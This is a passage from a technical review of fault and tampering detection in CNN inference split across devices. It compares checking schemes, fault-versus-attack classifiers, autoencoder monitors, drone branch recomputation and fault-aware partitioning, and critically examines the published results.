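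| Tampered nodes | Node 2 sends | Node 3 sends | Node 4 computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 6 | 6 | correct |
| node 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | alarm, corrected to 6 |
| node 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | no alarm, wrong |
| both | 5 | 9 | 10 | alarm, "corrected" to 10, still wrong |

Node 4 can only check whether node 3 processed its input correctly. If node 2's output is false, node 4's reference is false too. The third row shows that a single tampered node is enough to cause this. Node 3 computes correctly in that row, but it is untrusted, so it cannot serve as the checker for node 2.

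Asif and colleagues call this a significant limitation. They propose distributing the layers so that a trusted node follows every untrusted one, which requires at least half of the nodes in the chain to be trusted. But they also write that most nodes in such networks are inherently untrustworthy, and that nodes join and leave while the system is running. With two untrusted nodes placed at random in a five-node chain, four of the ten possible arrangements put them next to each other.

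Node 4 could also start from the output of node 1, the last trusted data, and recompute what nodes 2 and 3 should have produced. The work this takes depends on the layers. In the LeNet-5 chain, node 2 computes a convolution and node 3 only pools. Pooling keeps the channels separate, so node 4 could recompute a single filter of node 2, pool the result and compare it with the matching channel from node 3.

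If both untrusted nodes hold convolutions, most of the saving is lost, because each filter in the second convolution needs all the channels of the first. Checking one filter of node 2 takes 15,000 multiplications if node 1's output is reliable. If node 1 is untrusted too, the checker must start from the image and recompute all of node 1's layer, which brings the total to 132,600.

The same problem affects a single untrusted node that holds two convolutional layers. Asif and colleagues write that SHEATH can protect several layers on one node. For this to save computation, the node would have to send both the feature map between its layers and its final output, and the trusted node would have to check them in order. This could also work for two untrusted nodes in a row if both sent their outputs to the trusted node. Sending the extra output would increase traffic, and any error in the first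 output would force the trusted node to recompute everything after it.

Voting at every stage avoids this weakness but needs more devices. In *An Efficient Distributed Machine Learning Inference Framework with Byzantine Fault Detection*, Zhou, Mohan and colleagues (2025) propose a form of redundancy that uses fewer resources, for devices that may send arbitrary false data. They derive how many inferences it takes to detect an attack for a given amount of extra computation. As a simplified example, a system that repeats one inference in ten, chosen at random, on independent devices does about 10% more computation. It needs ten images on average to catch a node that falsifies its output for every image, and users may already have acted on the wrong answers by then.

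### Damage from adjacent tampered nodes

No published study appears to measure how far accuracy falls when two adjacent nodes alter their data. SHEATH's threat model allows attacks on several nodes only if no two are consecutive, and Adeyemo and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* examines a device and a server, so only one node is untrusted.

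Patel and colleagues consider one or more malicious devices, but their main results concern detection. They report 95% accuracy, an F1 score above 0.97 and about 2% overhead, but do not give separate figures for one and several tampered nodes. Their detector assumes that the defender already knows something about the complete network's feature maps. This might help when two adjacent nodes are untrusted, because a comparison with known normal feature maps does not depend on what the previous node sent.

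The closest measurement is Zhang and colleagues' test of resetting many ResNet152 layers at once, which gave a poor result. The test changed weights rather than feature maps, but this is still a reason not to predict the damage from several nodes by testing each one separately.

Adjacency itself may have little effect on the size of the damage, because in the additive bound the later layers can enlarge an error by the same factor whether or not the next node is sound. However, it can weaken the defence. A trusted node after each of two tampered nodes can remove most of their effect, but that effect can persist when the tampered nodes are in a row. When SHEATH's check fails in this way, the best available guide to the damage is therefore the accuracy without SHEATH. In EdgeCNN, that accuracy ranged from 85.49% down to 4.23%, depending on the alteration.

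## Monitoring the data sent between devices

SHEATH's check can detect that a feature map is wrong, but not what caused the error. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause can fail against another. *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that computes the head of a split network and sends the feature map to a server. If the vehicle's hardware is defective, the server can run the whole network on the raw camera data and guide the vehicle to a safe place, with some delay. If someone is altering data on the wireless link, the vehicle can encrypt the link and temporarily run a smaller, less accurate network on board. Swapping the two remedies would not work well, because the attacker could also alter the raw camera data, and the smaller network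 would run on the defective hardware.

In control engineering, Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) use the term "threat discrimination" for telling cyberattacks apart from faults. They add that after a cyberattack it may be better to shut down the whole system than to repair it while the attacker is still active, though few operators would do that for a single faulty chip.

### Clean, faulty or attacked

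The 2025 classifier by Esposito and colleagues distinguished faults from attacks but could not detect whether a feature map was corrupted, because it treated every one as corrupted. It classified 75.91% to 93.91% of feature maps correctly, depending on how strongly the network compressed them, and was biased toward labeling them as attacks. The researchers suspect that the 50 images they started from were too few.

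In 2026, Esposito and colleagues added a class for clean feature maps and used 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split a ResNet-50 with a bottleneck that reduces the feature map to between 1 and 12 channels. Their classifier, a small fully connected network, runs on the server beside the tail and gives each feature map one of three labels:

- Clean means that the head processed an unaltered image correctly.
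- Faulty means that hardware errors corrupted the head's calculation.
- Attacked means that the hardware worked but someone had altered the image.

The fault model is based on how a GPU multiplies large matrices. The GPU divides the matrices into blocks and assigns them to its computing units, so one defective unit can damage several blocks in a similar way. In each run, the researchers corrupted 20–100% of the blocks and 2–10% of the neurons in each of those blocks. The share of wrong values in a layer's output therefore ranged from 0.4% (0.2 × 0.02) to 10% (1 × 0.1). These faults are much more severe than the single bit flips in many other experiments.

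The attacker knows the head's weights and can query the tail, but can change only the image, by amounts too small for a person to notice. The head and tail keep their correct weights and the link is secure, so the study does not cover a tampered node.

Faulty feature maps differ from clean ones much more than attacked ones do. With three channels, after the scaling step that precedes classification, the values were:

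| Class | Standard deviation | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | −4.91 | 6.96 |
| Attacked | 0.74 | −7.44 | 7.94 |
| Faulty | 0.11 | −2.84 | 3.77 |

The small spread of the faulty values is surprising, because bit flips can create enormous numbers. The paper does not explain it, but the scaling step may be the reason. Scaling divides values by a standard deviation, and a few enormous values would make that standard deviation so large that all ordinary values end up close to zero. A range check like Ranger's would have to run before scaling, since the scaled faulty values all lie within the clean range. The classifier must also use something other than spread, because with two channels it still recognised 97.52% of the faulty maps, although their standard deviation of 0.65 was close to the 0.72 of clean ones.

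| Channels | F1 score | Added computation | Clean maps labelled attacked | Attacked maps labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.04% | 26.59% | 15.66% | 13.06% |
| 2 | 96.66% | 26.74% | 6.43% | 2.86% |
| 3 | 97.84% | 31.07% | 4.42% | 2.01% |
| 6 | 96.09% | 33.33% | 5.22% | 6.53% |
| 9 | 98.51% | 34.32% | 0.40% | 4.02% |
| 12 | 98.65% | 34.52% | 0.80% | 4.02% |

*For 12 channels, the published shares for attacked maps add up to only 91%, so the last figure is uncertain.*

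The researchers recommend three channels as the best compromise. Their F1 score of 97.84% may be slightly too high, because their per-class results work out to about 96.8%. The added computation runs on the server at the same time as the tail, so it should cause little delay. In a chain of small devices, the receiving node would have to do this work itself.

Esposito and colleagues compared their classifier with two existing methods, which they adapted to the same data. With three channels, the attack detector scored 84.58% and increased computation by 178.3%. The fault detector increased it by only 0.06% but scored 66.67%. A detector that always raises an alarm would also score 66.67% if half of the test maps were corrupted, so the adapted fault detector probably did not work at all.

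The test set contained equal numbers of clean, faulty and attacked maps, but in normal use nearly all maps are clean. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, the three-channel classifier would correctly flag about one attacked image per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 44 clean ones, so only 2% of its attack alarms would be real. With nine channels, about 19% would be real.

### Learning what normal data look like

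A detector can also learn only what normal feature maps look like and flag everything else. Yousefi and Debroy do this with a variational autoencoder in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*. Its encoder compresses a feature map into 128 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the map from them. They train the autoencoder only on normal feature maps, so it should rebuild those well and manipulated ones badly.

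Noise on the link makes monitoring harder because the autoencoder also rebuilds noisy feature maps badly. In a first test on VGG19, a version that did not account for noise wrongly flagged 0.4% of normal feature maps on a quiet link and 30.1% on a noisy one.

To reduce these false alarms, the researchers assume that interference comes in bursts that change a few values strongly. They measure the size of the rebuilding errors with the median and the median distance from the median, which such bursts hardly affect. For example, errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.24, a median of 0.2 and a median distance from the median of 0.1. If a burst turns the 0.4 into 50, the mean rises to 10.16 but the other two numbers stay the same.

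The detector combines these statistics with the total reconstruction error and how far the 128 numbers are from their usual values. A second algorithm draws a boundary around the normal combinations and flags anything outside it.

The attacker in this study intercepts the feature map on its way to the server and replaces it with a synthetic one that resembles normal data. This is more like a tampered node than altering an image is, because a tampered node can also replace its output. The table shows the detector's AUROC against an attack of strength 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROC is the same ROC score used in the SHEATH tests, and 0.5 means guessing.

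| Network and cut | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.619 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.943 |

Yousefi and Debroy summarise their result as an AUROC of up to 90%, but the scores range from worse than guessing to perfect. Under severe noise, the detector scored 1.000 for VGG19 cut at layer 16, 0.994 at layer 18 and only 0.555 at layer 20. They explain that synthetic feature maps from deeper layers resemble normal ones more closely. Severe noise can therefore leave the detector close to guessing, even though it hardly lowers VGG19's accuracy.

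The detector takes 6.5 to 47 milliseconds per feature map on a server with a GPU, and each point where the CNN is split needs its own autoencoder. Small devices would struggle to run it. For example, VGG19's feature map at layer 20 has 100,352 values, and one fully connected layer from these to 128 outputs needs 12.8 million weights, about 200 times as many as all of LeNet-5. Training also requires a period without attacks, because if a node has already been tampered with when the system starts, the autoencoder learns its false output as normal.

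### Recomputing one random branch

Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2023), in *Secure Deep Learning-based Distributed Intelligence on Pocket-sized Drones*, check the calculation instead of looking for unusual values. Their 27-gram drone follows a person by estimating the person's position from camera images. The drone computes the first layers of a modified MobileNetV2 and sends the result over Wi-Fi to an untrusted laptop, which computes the middle layers. The drone then computes the last layers.

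The researchers divided the middle layers into N = 8 branches that receive the same input and exchange no data. For each image, the drone also computes one randomly chosen branch and compares the result with the laptop's, bit by bit. It can recompute several layers in a row without computing the other seven branches, which avoids the extra work that checking consecutive convolutions takes in an ordinary CNN. Both devices use integer arithmetic, so rounding causes no false alarms.

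In the initial division of the network, the first layers take 25.7 million multiply-and-add steps and the middle layers take 63.3 million, of which one branch takes about 7.9 million. The branched networks estimated positions about as well as the original MobileNetV2. However, dividing an existing network this way requires retraining.

If the laptop corrupts k of the N branches, the drone notices with probability k/N per image. Over n corrupted images, the probability of at least one alarm is

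1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

| Corrupted images | One of 8 branches corrupted | Two of 8 branches corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 65.6% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 88.2% | 99.0% |
| 23 | 95.4% | 99.9% |

Cereda and colleagues report a 95% chance of detection within two seconds. With one corrupted branch, reaching 95% takes 23 images, which would require 11.5 images per second, but they give the system's highest speed as about 8. At that speed, the chance of detection within two seconds is 88%, and reaching 95% takes almost three seconds. Detection takes eight images on average, or one second. In a flight test, the drone detected a continuous attack within a second and hovered until the attack ended.

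The drone steers by false data until the alarm, and the paper does not measure how much one corrupted branch shifts the estimated position. After an alarm, the drone can switch to a smaller network that runs entirely on board. In flight tests without attacks, this network kept the drone an average of 0.99 metres from its intended position, compared with 0.68 metres for the larger one. The drone can switch without identifying the cause, because the smaller network does not use the laptop, whether it is tampered with or broken. The cause would matter later, when someone has to decide whether to repair the laptop or investigate an intrusion.

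### Corruption unlike the training data

Esposito and colleagues tested their classifier on the same kinds of faults and the same attack used to train it. It must give every feature map one of three labels, but the tests do not show which it would give a map from a node with reversed weights or with values set to zero. A "clean" label would let the tampering through, while an "attacked" label would make the system reject a good image.

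The label "faulty" could mislead too, because a self-test may find nothing wrong with a tampered node's hardware. Even a correct "faulty" label does not rule out an attack, because some hardware faults are deliberate. *AFarePart* (2025) treats accidental errors and those an attacker provokes in the hardware as one category, since both corrupt the calculation in similar ways.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether detectors can catch types of attack they weren't trained on. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that four detectors of network attacks were almost perfect on known attacks but missed 24% to 77% of the traffic from types absent from their training data. By contrast, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a detector trained on one type of image attack still worked well on others.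 Neither study used feature maps from split networks, so it remains unclear whether detectors that monitor those would catch unfamiliar attacks.

An autoencoder trained only on normal data should depend less on known attacks. However, Yousefi and Debroy chose their measurements to expose one attack, which also uses an autoencoder, and tested only that one. Two detectors in the network-traffic study also learned only from harmless data, but they did not close the gap when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

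Yousefi and Debroy did not test hardware errors as a separate class. A few bit flips that produce enormous values in a feature map would look much like a burst of interference. The total reconstruction error would rise, but the two median-based statistics would hardly change, so the detector might accept a harmful fault as ordinary noise.

The drone's check needs no examples of corruption. Any difference in the recomputed branch triggers an alarm, whether it comes from a bit flip, an altered weight or added noise. But the check would not detect an altered camera image, because the drone and the laptop would both compute correctly from the same false input. It could also miss a brief hardware fault, since a fault that corrupts one branch for a single image has only a one-in-eight chance of being in the branch the drone recomputes.

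## Dividing the network with faults in mind

Checks and monitors act only after a node has sent wrong data. Engineers can also consider faults earlier, when they decide which device computes which layers. Most planning tools ignore faults. *CNNParted* (Kreß, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2023) estimates the time and energy each possible cut would take, including the link between the two devices. *AFarePart* (December 2025) and *RAPID-DNN* (October 2026) also estimate the expected loss of accuracy from hardware faults. The same five researchers wrote both papers, with Mukta Debnath of the University of Calcutta as first author.

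Both papers divide a network between two accelerator designs: Eyeriss, which Li and colleagues also modelled, and SIMBA, which spreads its work over several small chips. The accelerators take the place of nodes, although they may be in the same device.

### Three costs for every plan

A plan P assigns each layer l to a device P(l). RAPID-DNN compares plans by three costs:

latency = Σ t(l, P(l))

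energy = Σ e(l, P(l))

expected loss = average of (fault-free accuracy − accuracy with faults)

Here t and e are the time and energy that layer l needs on its device, and the average is over repeated trials with random faults.

With two devices, the 20 layers of ResNet18 can be assigned in more than a million ways, and the 52 layers of MobileNetV2 in about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Both papers therefore search for good plans with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 60 random plans, each a list such as 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 that gives the device number for each layer. In each of 60 rounds, it makes new plans by swapping sections between pairs of plans and changing some entries at random, then keeps the best 60 of the old and new plans. It prefers a plan if no other plan is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one.

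RAPID-DNN allows each accelerator at most three separate runs of consecutive layers. From the best plans, the researchers choose the one with the lowest expected loss among those that take at most 15% more time and 50% more energy than CNNParted's plan.

AFarePart also repeats its search during operation, using current measurements, if the estimated accuracy loss exceeds a threshold (1% in the tests). Each search evaluates about 3,600 plans, and measuring accuracy requires test images with known labels. A small device would struggle to run this search while also processing camera images.

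### Layer sensitivity

Testing every layer of every plan would take too long, so RAPID-DNN first identifies the layers in which faults do the most harm. The sensitivity of layer l is the average accuracy lost when faults affect that layer only:

S_l = (1/N) × Σ (A_clean − A_k(l))

A_clean is the accuracy without faults, A_k(l) is the accuracy in trial k, and N is the number of trials. If a network with 80% accuracy scores 50%, 60% and 70% in three trials, the layer's sensitivity is (30 + 20 + 10)/3 = 20 percentage points.

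The researchers ran 50 trials per layer, corrupting a single bit in 1% of the layer's numbers, and averaged the results over weights, activations and seven kinds of fault. For every plan, the search then tests the two or three most sensitive layers individually and the remaining layers together.

| Network | Most sensitive layers | Sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution; first convolution | 57.85; 36.35 |
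| SqueezeNet | first convolution; the two parts of the next module | 31.53; 24.05 and 19.01 |
| ResNet18 | first convolution; one convolution in each of the first two residual blocks | 39.25; 15.89 and 12.70 |
| VGG16 | last classifier layer; second convolution | 18.25; 15.14 |
| MobileNetV2 | one convolution in each of blocks 2, 7 and 14 | 20.37; 18.36; 17.63 |

These scores are hard to reconcile with the tests on whole networks. Corrupting 1% of the numbers in ResNet18's first convolution causes a loss of 39.25 points, but random flips in 10% of the numbers across the whole network cause a loss of only 21.2 points under CNNParted's plan. One reason may be that the scores include bursts, structured patterns and targeted faults, which the whole-network tests leave out.

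This explanation is barely sufficient for AlexNet's second convolution. If those three kinds of fault cut accuracy to zero and flips in the lowest bits had no effect, the other three kinds would have to lower accuracy by about 58 points on average for the explanation to hold. That is as much as they lower it at ten times the fault rate across the whole network. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking layers than for predicting how much accuracy will drop.

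### Do early layers matter most?

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites earlier work showing that the lower layers of convolutional networks are more fragile than the higher ones. In *SANAI*, a few early or narrow layers with few weights were fragile, while the large late layers were robust. RAPID-DNN's scores partly support this pattern. Ten of the 13 layers in the table are near the input, but VGG16's most sensitive layer is its last, and MobileNetV2's most sensitive layers are spread through the network.

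An independent test gave a different result for VGG16. In *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020) flipped one random bit in one layer's output at a time, 100 times per layer, and checked the answers on 5,000 ImageNet images. In VGG16 and VGG19, the first max-pooling layers were the most critical, and the convolutions became less critical from block to block. But in a 12-layer network for traffic signs, the last layer was the most critical.

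The two VGG16 results may differ because the experiments injected different numbers of faults. Beyer and colleagues injected one flip per run, while RAPID-DNN corrupts a fixed share of the layer's numbers. At 1%, that is 40,960 of the 4,096 × 1,000 weights in VGG16's last layer, but only about 369 of the 36,864 weights in its second convolution. The last layer therefore scored slightly higher with 111 times as many faulty weights. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) also attributes differences in fault tolerance among AlexNet's layers to their number of parameters and to how many layers lie between them and the output.

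The imbalance is reversed for activations. VGG16's second convolution outputs 3.2 million values, while its last layer outputs only 1,000. RAPID-DNN averages weight and activation faults into one score, so the score does not show which kind of fault made the last layer look so sensitive.

A layer's sensitivity to faults also depends on the network's design. RAPID-DNN found AlexNet's first two layers to be the most sensitive, but faults there rarely changed the answer in Li and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because RAPID-DNN's AlexNet lacked the local response normalisation that protected those layers in Li and colleagues' version. RAPID-DNN used PyTorch, and its AlexNet has the same 61.1 million parameters as PyTorch's standard version, which omits that normalisation.

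Sensitivity also varies widely in other types of network. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) added noise to one layer at a time and found that the most sensitive layers of language models were more than ten times as sensitive as the least. Measuring sensitivity does not always require a full set of experiments. In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022), a fast estimate correctly identified the three most fragile convolutional layers of VGGNet-11. The researchers confirmed this by trying all 56 ways of keeping three convolutional layers fault-free.

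### Gains at different fault rates

RAPID-DNN's advantage over CNNParted depends strongly on how many numbers the faults corrupt.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Smallest gain (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| 5% | 2.08 | 12.74 (SqueezeNet) |
| 10% | 3.61 (AlexNet) | 18.50 (SqueezeNet) |
| 20% | 1.12 (AlexNet) | 45.46 (ResNet18) |

The paper's headline result, an average gain of 9.81 points, is for random bit flips in 10% of the numbers:

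| Network | No faults | CNNParted | RAPID-DNN | Added latency | Added energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.1% | 13.54% | 17.15% | 9.65% | 9.52% |
| SqueezeNet | 67.4% | 23.57% | 42.06% | 14.8% | 9.3% |
| ResNet18 | 85.2% | 63.98% | 79.70% | 0.72% | 1.49% |
| VGG16 | 87.9% | 66.07% | 72.98% | 2.27% | 2.74% |
| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | 70.28% | 74.59% | −0.06% | 0.75% |

Gains vary widely around the average. ResNet18 recovers about three quarters of its lost accuracy with almost no overhead, while AlexNet still misclassifies more than 80% of images.

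The reported average increases are 2.38% in latency and 3.34% in energy. These figures come from the totals for all five networks, and VGG16 accounts for three quarters of the total latency. If each network counts equally, the average increases are 5.5% and 4.8%.

All the accuracy figures come from the same 512 images, which are easier than the full ImageNet test. AlexNet, for example, scores 77.1% on them and about 56.5% on the full test. A gain of 0.48 to 1.26 points at the 1% fault rate amounts to between two and seven images. The latency and energy figures are estimates from software models of the two accelerators, and the researchers leave tests on physical chips for future work.

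A fault rate of 10% is also far above what radiation causes. At the natural rate that Li and colleagues used, VGG16's 138 million 16-bit weights would have about one bit flip in two and a half years. Corrupting 10% of the weights would take 13.8 million flips.

Such rates are more plausible in memory that runs below its safe voltage to save energy. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) reports that bit errors increase exponentially as the voltage falls below that level, and that tolerating errors in 1% of bits saves roughly 30% of the memory's energy. RAPID-DNN's main test flips one bit in 10% of 16-bit numbers, or about 0.6% of all bits, which is roughly comparable to that 1% error rate. However, low-voltage errors tend to recur in the same memory cells, whereas RAPID-DNN draws new fault locations for every trial.

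### Where the gain could come from

Moving a layer to another device reduces the expected loss only if faults on that device are rarer or less harmful. Suppose device A corrupts 1% of its numbers, device B makes no errors, and B has time for only one of ResNet18's three most sensitive layers. If the losses add up, the expected loss is 15.89 + 12.70 = 28.59 points when B runs the first convolution, the most sensitive of the three, and 39.25 + 15.89 = 55.14 points when B runs the least sensitive. If both devices corrupt 1% of their numbers, the total is 67.84 points wherever the layers run.

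The published description of RAPID-DNN matches the case with equal devices. Its injection procedure takes an array of numbers, a fault probability and a type of bit flip, but no information about the accelerator, and both accelerators use 16-bit fixed-point numbers. Every plan therefore has the same expected loss, and the search can improve only on random variation between trials. However, at a 20% fault rate, ResNet18 scored 70.84% with RAPID-DNN's plan and 25.38% with CNNParted's, averaged over 50 trials, and chance cannot explain that difference.

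Different number formats could produce a gain, but not in this setup. In *Automated Deep Neural Network Inference Partitioning for Distributed Embedded Systems*, Kreß, El Annabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an Eyeriss-like and a SIMBA-like accelerator that did differ in bit width. Accuracy rose as they ran more layers on the 16-bit Eyeriss-like accelerator, even without faults.

The RAPID-DNN experiments most likely used different fault rates for the two accelerators, but the paper does not report them. It attributes part of the overhead to moving critical layers to more fault-resilient accelerator configurations, without explaining what makes them more resilient. AFarePart describes an option that injects faults only into the layers on one accelerator, which would make placement matter. It also refers to "more reliable accelerators", but its example settings give one fault rate for weights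 and one for activations, with no separate rates for Eyeriss and SIMBA. Until the researchers publish separate rates, the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a real pair of devices would achieve.

Real devices can differ in how reliably they compute. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (Salami, Onural and colleagues, 2020) lowered the voltage of three identical FPGA boards. The boards worked correctly down to an average of 570 millivolts, but this limit varied by 31 millivolts between them, so at some voltages one board computes correctly while another makes errors. Designers can also create differences in reliability deliberately. *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an accelerator with a separate, better protected unit for the most important calculations.

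Another test in the RAPID-DNN paper suggests that the measured sensitivities contribute little. When the researchers gave every layer the same sensitivity, average accuracy at the 10% fault rate was still 55.03%, compared with 57.30% with measured scores and 47.49% for CNNParted. The measurements therefore account for 2.27 points of the 9.81-point gain over CNNParted.

The published procedure breaks ties in favour of earlier layers, so equal scores would make it treat the first two or three layers as critical. In AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the measurements selected those same layers. AlexNet's accuracy was identical with measured and equal scores, but SqueezeNet's differed by 6.04 points, more than any other network's. If the tie rule applied in this test, SqueezeNet's difference must come from randomness in the search. The researchers do report that equal scores made the results for SqueezeNet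 and MobileNetV2 vary more from one search to the next.

### Costs that a chain of devices would add

Neither paper counts the time or energy spent sending data between accelerators, although CNNParted was designed to include it. The omission matters less for two accelerators on one chip than for separate devices on a network.

ResNet18's feature map in the first residual blocks has 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 values, or 3.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Sending it over gigabit Ethernet takes at least 3.2 milliseconds. RAPID-DNN's plan reportedly added only 0.26 milliseconds to ResNet18's latency, about a twelfth of the time that one extra transfer would take. Cutting inside a residual block is worse because the device must also send the data on the skip connection, so Kreß and colleagues advise against it.

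Transfer overhead affects small networks most. Kreß and colleagues (2024) looked at plans for splitting networks across up to four accelerators connected by Gigabit Ethernet. Only one of the 14 near-optimal plans they found for SqueezeNet used all four accelerators, compared with 19 of 50 for the larger EfficientNet-B0.

### Are flips in the lowest bits harmless?

RAPID-DNN and AFarePart disagree about flips in the lowest four of 16 bits. In RAPID-DNN's tests, such flips in 10% of the numbers left all five networks within 0.1 points of their fault-free accuracy. AFarePart tested only such flips and reported large losses:

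| Network | CNNParted | AFarePart | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% | 69.2% | 27.7 |
| SqueezeNet | 38.2% | 61.8% | 23.6 |
| ResNet18 | 70.5% | 81.2% | 10.7 |

*Accuracy with flips in both weights and activations.*

AlexNet reached 81.0% accuracy under AFarePart's plan with flips in the weights alone. Its fault-free accuracy on these images is therefore probably at least 81%, which means the flips lowered accuracy by about 40 points under CNNParted's plan.

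AFarePart's fault rate is eight times RAPID-DNN's, measured in bit flips per number. Each of the four lowest bits flips with a probability of 20%, which gives an average of 0.8 flips per number and makes 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59% of the numbers wrong. RAPID-DNN's 10% rate gives 0.1 flips per number.

The higher rate alone is unlikely to explain the losses, because these errors are small. If the lowest bit is worth one unit, AFarePart's flips cause a typical error of about 4.1 units per number and RAPID-DNN's about 1.5. Rounding a 16-bit number to 12 bits causes a typical error of 4.6 units, and Kreß and colleagues (2024) note that CNNs usually lose little accuracy even with 8-bit numbers. AFarePart also injected faults only into the earlier convolutional layers, which makes a loss of 40 points even more surprising.

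The number format could explain the disagreement because it limits the size of the error. In a format with eight fractional bits, as in the earlier example of the corrupted 1.5, flips in the lowest four bits can change a number by up to 15/256, or about 0.06, which is larger than many trained weights. If the format covers only the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the largest change is about 0.0002. Neither injection procedure specifies the range.

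If both papers fitted the number format closely to the values, RAPID-DNN's result is more credible. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* also found flips in the lowest bits harmless, although in floating-point numbers. AFarePart's choice of bits is also unusual because it assumes that errors are more frequent in the lowest bits, whereas Stutz and colleagues model low-voltage memory errors as equally likely in every bit.

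### Random faults and tampered nodes

For random faults, planning is useful when devices have different, known error rates. Even if devices are equally reliable, sensitivity scores can show which layers to protect. *SANAI* protects only the most fragile layers of an 8-bit ResNet-18, which hold 24.8% of its weights. With 6% of bits wrong, the network kept 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and protecting another 8% of the weights brought no improvement. However, the test assumes that errors occur only in the protected layers.

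When a device stops, copies of its layers on other devices can take over. *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems* (2026) describes FRIM, a system that keeps copies of parts of a network on several nodes and adjusts how many there are. For training, the paper describes a method that predicts how likely each part is to fail and chooses the number of copies accordingly.

Planning of this kind offers little protection against a tampered node. It averages the expected loss over random faults, but an attacker can choose the worst ones, as in the attack that ruined ResNet-18 with 13 bit flips. Moving the sensitive layers to other nodes does not help much either, because replacing the weights of any single layer in Mohammed and colleagues' tests reduced the score to 16% or less.

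*RAPID-DNN* explicitly excludes active attackers. *AFarePart* includes attackers who provoke hardware faults, but tests only random flips in the lowest four bits, which an attacker has no reason to prefer.

Planning could make tampering easier if devices report their own error rates. A tampered node that reports no errors would look like the most reliable device in the chain, so the planner would give it the most sensitive layers. Planners therefore need error rates measured by a trusted node, but a tampered node could still compute correctly during the measurement and send false data afterwards.
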